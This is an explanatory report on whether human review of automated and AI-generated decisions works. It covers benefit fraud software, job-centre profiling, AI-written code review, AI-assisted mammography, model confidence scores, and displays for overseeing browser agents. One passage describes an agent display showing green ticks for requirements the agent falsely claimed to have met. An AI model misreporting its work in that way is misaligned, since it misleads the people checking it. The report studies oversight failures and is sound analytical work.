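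### Michigan's fraud findings with and without an investigator

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) found that 20 of the 41 policies he surveyed legally distinguish solely automated decisions from those with human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight such policies expect. Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed fraud findings made with and without human involvement, so its figures offer some evidence on whether that involvement made a difference.

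The agency launched its software, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), in October 2013. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, when MiDAS found a discrepancy in a claimant's records, it sent her a questionnaire, ran the case through a decision tree and issued a finding. It could then take the money from her wages or tax refund. Justia's summary of an appeal court ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), says a claimant was found to have committed fraud if she didn't return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

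In August 2017 the agency published the results of its review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered people who had received a fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 and hadn't appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

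News reports often give an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that this figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those made by the computer alone, but this doesn't measure how many errors the investigators caught. The agency didn't assign cases to them at random. It says in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the staff-involved cases included contact with the claimant, whereas the computer could decide against people who had never replied. The review also left out everyone an investigator had cleared, since they received no penalty. If 85% of the people whose cases went to investigators had been wrongly flagged, and investigators never cleared anyone who had committed fraud, they must have cleared about 86% of the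 wrongly flagged people to bring the error rate down to 44%. If only 44% had been wrongly flagged, the investigators may have cleared nobody.

The reasons for the reversals help explain why investigators let errors through. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the staff-involved cases and reversed 47.5%. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of those reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost his job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Averaging gives him $400 in each of the 13 weeks, so he appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who also averaged his wages would confirm the finding however long she spent on the file, unless she asked the employer for weekly figures. Another 15%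 of reversals came after staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. Investigators with more time to call people might have caught some of those errors.

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most of the cases reversed in the full review, people had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. It also reversed wage-averaging cases whenever the employer failed to supply weekly figures, though the missing figures didn't show that the claimant was innocent. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions under political pressure, and it is unclear whether that led it to reverse too many or too few.

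Michigan cut staff before it launched MiDAS. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim of the project was to eliminate more than 400 workers, about a third of the staff. The state instead attributed its plan to lay off up to about 400 of 1,200 workers to a fall in federal funding and a halving of caseloads since 2009, according to *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012), an Associated Press story carried by WNMU-FM. A spokesman quoted by Michigan Public (2012) said 432 layoffs would save about $35 million a year. Both explanations could be true if falling funds forced the cuts and the agency expected software to absorb the work. But cases from the old system still made up 33% of the agency's workload in 2014, according to Government Technology, and a contractor expected the backlog to continue. The published review doesn't report how long investigators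 spent on each case, so it can't show whether the cuts made them less careful.

The agency's director switched off automatic findings around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency said trained staff decided every fraud case from then on. Michigan Public (2016) reported in May that many people involved in the process doubted this, and a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center said the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. Logs of when and for how long staff opened each file could have helped settle the dispute. Claimants waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

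Green's criticism partly fits Michigan. Investigators had handled thousands of wrong findings, and a rule that merely required human involvement would have allowed them. However, the main cause seems to have been a bad method the agency had adopted, and reviewers cannot be expected to catch an error that their employer treats as correct.

### Polish clerks who almost never disagreed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to decide what help each unemployed person could get. A clerk interviewed the person at a computer, and the software combined the answers with demographic data. It gave each entry between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people* describes 24 questions that measured how far someone was from the labour market and how ready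 they were to enter it. The questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. The total score put the person in one of three profiles, which contained 2%, 65% and 33% of the unemployed. The profile determined which kinds of help were available.

Clerks were supposed to have the final say and could accept or refuse each profile on screen. Early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they refused just under one in 100. This was mainly because they lacked the time to consider the decision in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile.

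More time would have addressed only part of this. Clerks had little to explain if they accepted the profile but took a personal risk if they changed it, much like the naviHealth case managers who could be disciplined for departing from a prediction. The labour ministry also presented the tool as advisory while wanting job centres to decide more uniformly, and a supervisor who cared about uniformity would have welcomed a low override rate.

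The rate may also understate the clerks' influence. They entered the answers, so a clerk who thought someone needed a particular kind of help could have chosen answers that led to the profile for that help. The software would then have recorded that she agreed with it. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show how often clerks privately disagreed, or how many profiles were wrong.

Poland's data protection authority, its ombudsman, civil society groups and trade unions raised concerns about the system. The government decided to scrap it, and its use ended in 2019.

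### What a low override rate can mean

An override rate of 1% could come from accurate software or from reviewers who approve almost everything. If p is the share of decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers correct and f the share of right decisions that they change by mistake, then

override rate = pd + (1 − p)f

The number of overrides alone can't determine how often the software is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers catch, or how often they overturn correct decisions. In the table, three invented offices each handle 10,000 decisions and override 100 of them. In the first, the software is good and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. In the second, a fifth of the software's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch only one error in 20. The third office's software is equally poor, and its reviewers change decisions at random, correcting 20 errors but also overturning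 80 correct decisions.

| Office | Wrong before review | Wrong after review | Seeded errors caught | Wrong in a recheck of 200 approved decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 125 | 25 | 80% | 0 or 1 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 1,900 | 5% | about 38 |
| Poor software, random changes | 2,000 | 2,060 | 1% | about 40 |

Staff may rarely override an automated system even when it is faulty. The US Department of Veterans Affairs automated its disability ratings to save paperwork and staff. Charette, citing the judge and legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, reports that staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings, although the system awarded significantly more than human raters would have. A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants changed 63% of recommendations and made slightly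 larger errors than people who couldn't change any.

Planting errors in the queue measures d directly and can also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. If each office planted 200, the first would catch about 160 and the second about ten, a difference too large to be chance. But the result applies only to the kinds of error that the office plants.

Whoever rechecks a random sample of approved decisions should decide each case without seeing the first outcome, because she may otherwise defer to it too. If she finds no errors in 200 decisions, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%. The office should also recheck some of the overrides, which is the quickest way to identify reviewers like those in the third office, whose changes are wrong 80% of the time.

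Time logs are easier to collect, but they are better at ruling out careful review than at confirming it. A reviewer who approves a 12-page file in four seconds hasn't read it, but one who keeps it open for 20 minutes may have read it closely or been doing something else. Logs are most useful together with seeded errors, because an office can then see whether reviewers who spend longer also catch more.

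These methods would have failed in Michigan if the people who designed the seeded errors or did the rechecks had also averaged wages over the quarter. Those people would have needed weekly payroll records and a correct reading of the law. At U.S. Bank, planting errors among the alerts would have tested only the investigators. To test the cap as well, the bank had to sample the cases it had kept out of the queue, as it did until 2012. An employer could similarly mix 50 low-scoring applications with the high-scoring ones, hide the scores and ask a manager whom she would interview.

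## Telemetry, surveys and interviews from software and office work

Inspectors and reporters had to piece together how banks, insurers and benefit agencies reviewed automated decisions, but software companies routinely log much of this information. A developer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can read, comment on, and approve or reject. Once approved, the changes are merged into the shared code, and if they cause trouble, a developer can undo them with another change, called a revert. The system records who took each step and when. AI tools now write much of this code, so each pull request they produce is an automated proposal that a person can accept or reject.

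Code review should be easier to keep up with than review of decisions about people. A faulty change may fail a test or crash a program within minutes, whereas a rent award that is too low produces no such signal. The colleague who approves a bad change may have to work with it later, and she can ask its author what it was for. Developers can usually undo a mistake, but a benefit office can't undo a month in which a family fell behind on its rent. Errors that are easier to catch and undo also justify less checking, though, so a software team that leaves some changes unread may be making a sensible choice.

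### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

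Active developers at the company opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably caused only part of it. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. They describe the gain in output as an upper bound rather than an industry average because conditions at the company were so favourable. It paid for AI tools without limits on use, encouraged experiments, and had many newer projects, where AI raised output more than it did in old code. A company with smaller gains would add less to its reviewers' workload, but it might also lack the AI reviewers that took over much of the checking here.

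The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table converts the human shares into numbers per 100 pull requests at the start. The numbers are approximate because the shares and the volume may not cover exactly the same months.

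| What human reviewers did | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each one probably needed more reading. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

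An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, especially if an AI reviewer had already pointed out the small mistakes, so the fall in comments is weaker evidence of shallow review than it first appears. The growth in changes that no person reviewed is clearer. It was partly deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

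The logs are less informative about review time, because they record the hours between a colleague's first response and the merge but not the time the colleague spent reading. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer on this measure than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and received 9% more human comments. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with them. The extra hours could also be waiting time, which queueing models predict when work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it.

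Reviews with written comments became slower. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of these pull requests took at least 63 hours from the first edit to the merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays had shortened by then, mainly because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

The case is therefore weak support for the idea that a company can set an output target without harming human review. It's also uncertain how much of the harm the target caused. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose as each developer adopted AI and used it more. The target may have encouraged them to do so, but a company with equally enthusiastic developers and no target might have overwhelmed its reviewers too. The study by He and colleagues had no such company for comparison.

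### Whether reverts would reveal shallow review

The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that these measures miss many defects.

A steady merge rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence of quality. Reverts are better evidence, but developers mostly revert changes when the damage appears quickly and is easy to trace. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, and once colleagues have built on a faulty change, repairing it is often easier than removing it.

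In an invented example, 2% of changes contain a serious error, reviewers catch half of these, and one escaped error in five leads to a revert. Developers revert another 1% of changes for reasons unrelated to review, such as a postponed launch, so the total revert rate is 1.2%. If reviewers stopped catching anything, twice as many errors would escape, but the revert rate would rise only to 1.4%. If AI tools also halved the share of changes with errors over the same period, the rate would stay at 1.2%.

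The results for bug fixes are less reassuring. The estimates imply that, at the levels of AI use the company reached by April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes might have repaired new errors written by AI or old ones that nobody had had time to fix. He and colleagues did not have the records of reported bugs that could have distinguished the two.

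The researchers checked whether developers had to return to their AI-written changes soon afterwards. Within a week, these developers were more likely to submit a fix in the same project, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than fixing more mistakes. However, the check counted only fixes by the same developer within 14 days, so it would have missed a colleague's repair or one made a month later. Rereading a random sample from each of the first three rows of the table would give a more direct answer.

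### Far more code, slightly more software

If review is a bottleneck, a large rise in code should produce a smaller rise in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools raised commits (saved batches of edits) by 180%, but raised releases (packaged versions of a program that developers publish) by only 30%.

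In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood compares a 180% rise in commits with a 30% rise in releases. The commit figure includes the output of agents that work on their own, but the release figure excludes them because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before, and let σ measure how easily that material can substitute for human effort. If σ is below 1 and people do no more work than before, even an unlimited supply from the previous stage can multiply output by no more than

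(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

They estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, the limit is 1.26, so an infinite amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 26%.

Review is one of the human stages, but much of the shrinkage happens before a colleague could review anything. The table shows the effect of agents that work alongside a developer.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
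| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Part of the fall at the top may reflect AI's tendency to write longer code. Slow review could explain some of the gap between the 65% rise in pull requests and the 20% rise in releases, but so could testing, deciding what to build, or putting more changes into each release. Many public projects have only one developer, so there is no reviewer to wait for. The effect on releases also grew gradually over the 30 weeks after adoption and might have kept growing. The estimate of σ can't show how much slow review contributes, because Demirer and colleagues derived it from the same shrinking effects that it is meant to explain.

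*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports figures more closely related to review. After projects adopted AI, the mean number of pull requests opened rose from 5.1 to 6.3, while the mean number merged fell from 4.1 to 3.9. Merges fell from 80% of the number opened to 62%. Maintainers often work for free, and nobody can dismiss them for leaving a pull request unanswered. They may have run out of time or rejected weaker work, and the totals are consistent with either explanation. A few busy projects probably account for most of the change, since the medians were zero before and after.

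### Developers who feel rushed

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, asked reviewers whether they had wanted to look more closely than they did, something logs can't show. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

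The second column of the table gives the share of respondents who said they had each experience at least half the time. The other columns compare the present with the period before AI-assisted coding.

| Experience | At least half the time | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
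| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| A pull request merged before they could review it | 15% | 19% | 14% |

The interviews connect some of this pressure to targets. One developer said that performance reviews may give weight to numbers such as merging three pull requests a week. Another complained that managers expected AI to speed up work but made no allowance for review. A third said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9% of the people invited took the survey, and developers who were fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. The comparisons with earlier years also rely on memory.

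The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a 40-hour week. This figure includes code written by people as well as by AI, so the time spent reviewing colleagues' AI-written changes must be lower. The figure also seems to exclude the time developers spend checking their own AI tools' work before they submit it. The survey therefore doesn't show how many hours developers spend checking AI output in total.

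The self-reports partly match the logs from the company that doubled its output. Developers said they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to more often than before, and in the logs a smaller share of reviews had comments. But survey respondents reported no clear increase in pull requests merged without their review, while in the logs the share of pull requests merged with no human review nearly tripled. The companies may differ. The survey question also covers only changes that respondents had wanted to review, so it misses changes they didn't know about or were happy to leave to a machine.

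About 78% of respondents said that using AI to help them review had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who didn't, and slightly harder on average. Overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, which would produce this result even if the tools saved time.

Other research has found closer agreement between what developers say and what they do. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said AI had raised their productivity. Logs showed that the amount of code AI users wrote was growing by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Neither result shows whether anyone checked the code.

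### Lapses that people don't notice

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, most of them students, about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. The interviews could cover only the lapses that participants had noticed. When in a hurry, they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They described skimming summaries, approving commands without examining them, and checking only whether the finished program ran. Some kept exchanging messages with the AI, but only to tell it that something hadn't worked.

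Many of these choices were deliberate. The interviewees saved close reading for work that mattered and checked less after the AI had done well several times. But one said that when busy they might not realise they had stopped paying attention, and another noticed the lapse only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Dissanayake and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the error in 28 of these 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

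Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked produced more useful answers. They rated their checking 4.1 out of five on average when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they missed it. However, the ratings were informative mainly for comparing one person's answers across tasks. People who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than those who gave low ones, so a manager couldn't use the ratings to rank reviewers.

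Seeing the AI fail seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught the hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks that came right after one where the automatic checks had exposed an error, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference needs confirming. If it is confirmed, seeded errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert.

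Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer it took to find the error. According to the keyboard logs, participants typed nothing for 62% of the time when they fixed the error and 43% when they missed it, probably because they were reading the code or thinking about it. Software that measures productivity by keyboard activity would therefore have counted much of the more careful work as idle time.

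### Tutors with a light quota

Review can become tedious even without a demanding target. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and each tutor had to read and give feedback on at least five of its conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

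The tutors mostly found the work tolerable and felt free to do it in their own way. Their main complaints were that it was repetitive, that they couldn't see whether their feedback made any difference, and that it gave them little contact with students or one another. Faas and colleagues changed the software to let tutors share examples with colleagues and choose which conversations to read. Both changes helped, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered.

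They had good reason to doubt it, because the course used the feedback to update the assistant only once in the three months. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. A reviewer who never learns what became of her corrections may come to value them less, and so have less reason to check, even if she has few cases to close. The study can't show whether this made the tutors less careful, because nobody measured how many of the assistant's mistakes they missed.

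## Ways of protecting review time: selective checking and legal duties

Most of the reviewers described so far met their targets by looking less closely at each case. An organisation can instead fully review fewer cases, or make each check quicker. If the organisation has no reason of its own to do either, a law can require human review. The best evidence on choosing which cases to review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where researchers nearly halved the number of readings and then counted the cancers that screening had missed.

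### Fewer readings in breast screening

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either standard double reading or reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

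In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. In practice, 7.2% scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves.

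The last two rows of the table come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
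| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Hernström and colleagues counted readings rather than minutes, and radiologists may take longer over an image when they know nobody else will look at it. But the average reading would have to take almost 80% longer to cancel the time saved.

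Radiologists with AI support also found 29% more cancers, with almost no more false alarms. Finding more isn't always better, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of what the readers missed. About 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other had such cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, since the results are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

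Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the others were probably small cancers that the next screening would have caught, and some may have been harmless. All of them count as successes in the share of cancers found at screening, so the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit. The evidence on harmless cancers is mixed, because each group had three of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, but the AI group had 100 low-grade invasive cancers, compared with 67 in the other group.

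The software both chose which examinations got a second reader and helped radiologists find cancers by showing them scores and marks. That help may have made up for the lost second readings, so the trial doesn't show that an office could safely use a score to cut reviews without giving its reviewers better tools.

### What a benefit office would need to copy the trial

Every woman in the AI group whose examination was complete still had at least one trained reader. The software removed a second opinion, but the benefit office has only one reviewer per claim, so the same step there would remove the only check. If the office copied the trial exactly, it would give all 10,000 claims a 20-minute review and 7.2% of them a second one. That would take 3,573 hours a month, 29% less than the 5,000 hours needed by hand, so the trial does not support a plan that promises a 90% saving.

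The Swedish researchers could also check which readings were right. Biopsies showed whether the women radiologists recalled had cancer, and follow-up of at least two years revealed cancers among the women they had not recalled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 participants, in which cancer detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without (p = 0.052). The researchers would have had a chance to notice if many women with low scores had cancer. A benefit office has no registry of wrong awards. To learn whether its low-risk claims were low-risk, it would have to recheck a random sample of them, as U.S. Bank did until 2012 with the alerts below its cut-off.

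Calibrated scores are useful for planning as well as for ranking. If a manager knows what share of cases will score 10, they can work out how many second readings the team needs. But even Transpara placed only 7.2% of examinations in a group that should have held about 10%, so an office would have to monitor the distribution of its own scores and how often each score was wrong.

The radiologists were also free to disagree with the software, and often did. The program put 655 examinations in its extra-high-risk group, which radiologists were instructed to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. A case manager at naviHealth who disagreed with the software that often would have risked her job. The 16 radiologists were experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. If selective reading gives their successors 44% fewer images to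 learn from, it could slowly weaken the skill it depends on.

Hernström and colleagues caution that they tested one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, in a Swedish programme that calls few women back for further tests. A clinic elsewhere might need different thresholds.

### Tools that state their own confidence

Software that reads office documents rarely comes with a risk score as well tested as Transpara's, but a language model can output a confidence level with each answer. In July 2026, an independent researcher measured how much checking these confidence levels could save. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four language models on six financial services tasks, such as extracting terms from fund documents and checking whether an account balance added up.

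Each model worked in three set-ups. In the first, it only did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage for each answer and stated its confidence. In the third, it did all of this and then checked its own work. Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the least confident answers and stop when no more than 1% of all answers would still be wrong. He chose the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, because a real office has to set its rule before it knows where the errors are.

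| Set-up | Output to review | Same, with hindsight | Kept errors within 1% | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 | 96.2% | 9.7 |
| Sources and confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 94.8% | 11.9 |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 94.8% | 22.1 |

The 100% for the plain set-up is largely a result of the method, which lets reviewers sort answers only by stated confidence. A real office could sort by the amount of money involved or the type of case. It could also recheck a sample and find that some answers need no review. Every model extracted fund terms correctly every time in all three set-ups.

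Ahuja says that estimates made with hindsight understate the burden by a factor of about 2.7. That figure is 100% divided by 37.5%, so it applies only to the plain set-up. With sources and confidence, the ratio is about 1.2. With the self-check, the realistic estimate is lower than the hindsight one, even though hindsight should give the lowest possible figure. This could be because four of the 20 configurations let through too many errors, or because the two figures came from different sets of cases. The general warning still holds, since a threshold chosen after seeing the errors will look better than one chosen before.

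The confidence signals were weak at separating right answers from wrong ones. They averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, below Ahuja's minimum of 0.70 for using a tool in production. For summaries of real company filings, the score was 0.52. Reviewers could skip half of the review mainly because most of the tools' answers were already right.

Skipping half of the answers may also save much less than half of the time, because the least confident answers are probably the hardest to check. Ahuja counted answers rather than minutes. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which were cleaner than real ones, so a benefit office that receives photographs of crumpled payslips would probably have to review a larger share of answers.

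### A quicker display and the same missed errors

If an office can't safely review fewer cases, it can try to make each review faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft Research. In each, 12 participants supervised or checked an AI agent that uses a web browser to run errands and answer questions.

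In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary log, a long list of its actions with screenshots, and often missed small errors. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. Participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. In a flowchart, the overall process could look reasonable even when one step was wrong.

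For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant lines and images in the log. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes for each. Participants used the ordinary log for four answers and the new display with the linked list for the other four.

| Result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
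| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when they caught an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the new display, instead of 35. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers, so the new display did not help participants catch more errors. It did make them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. All of these results are uncertain because there were so few participants, and the range for the time saved includes zero.

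The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks that the display showed beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. The highlighted routes in the maze experiments, by contrast, showed the mistake itself. If the benefit office's screen showed only a tick and the words "income verified", rather than the payslip line with the £300, a reviewer might finish sooner and approve the wrong award with more confidence.

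A manager who saw faster reviews and more confident reviewers might also shorten the time allowed. Participants in this study had a browser and could redo the task themselves, but several told the researchers they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Machines that check machines

An office could also have a second AI system check the first and send only the doubtful cases to people. Suppose again that 500 of the benefit office's 10,000 awards are wrong. Reviewing every award for three minutes takes 500 hours and, by Lijo's formula, misses about 274 errors. If a machine checker instead flags 80% of the wrong awards and 5% of the right ones, reviewers receive 875 awards and need 292 hours to spend 20 minutes on each. They miss about seven of the 400 errors the checker flagged, and it failed to flag another 100, so about 107 remain. The office misses fewer errors than under the three-minute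 plan and uses less staff time.

The result depends on the checker making different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose 300 of the 500 wrong awards come from counting one-off pay as regular income, and the checker makes the same mistake. It would miss all 300 and catch 80% of the other 200. About 343 errors would go uncorrected, more than under the three-minute plan. The checker would also flag only 635 claims instead of 875, which a manager could mistake for an improvement in the first system.

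Ahuja's self-check is an extreme case, because the model reviewed its own answers. It took more than twice as long as the plain set-up and did not detectably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose in four comparisons and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-check did raise the share of quoted passages that actually appeared in the source, from 93% to 95%. A different model with different training might do better, though it could still miss some of the same errors.

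While scoring the tests, Ahuja also found that one answer key wrongly listed a client as meeting the legal thresholds for a professional investor. Two models that answered correctly lost marks, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja noticed the problem only because one result looked implausible. An office that tests a machine checker against past decisions could also penalize correct answers and reward errors if those decisions were wrong.

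Giving the checker different evidence should reduce the overlap. A program that compares the award with the employer's payroll records can catch an error that rereading the payslip would not reveal. Fixed rules can also catch some mistakes that language models make, such as faulty sums. People still have to recheck some of the claims the checker passed to measure how many errors it misses. In a random sample of 500 such claims, they would find about five or six errors if the checker's mistakes were independent and about 18 if it shared the misreading in the example. At 20 minutes per claim, this would take 167 hours, which is a lot of time for a monthly check but reasonable before the office relies on the system.

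### What the laws say about time

The methods described so far depend on an organisation wanting to find its errors. US law limits smear screeners to 100 slides a day, but none of the laws on automated decisions compared here sets a similar limit on the number of cases a reviewer handles or a minimum time for each case.

| Rule | On time or workload | On the reviewer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
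| GDPR, Article 22 | Nothing | A right to human intervention in some cases | May 2018 |
| EDPS guidance | Enough time, without a figure | Able to understand and override the system | 2025, as advice |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary support" | Competent, trained and with authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 1120 | Nothing on the length of a review | A licensed clinician who considers the patient's history | January 2025 |
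| Colorado's ADMT Act and rules | Review where "commercially reasonable" | Must carry out a meaningful review on request | January 2027, with enforcement restricted |
| California, SB 947 | Nothing | Must "corroborate" the decision | July 2027 |

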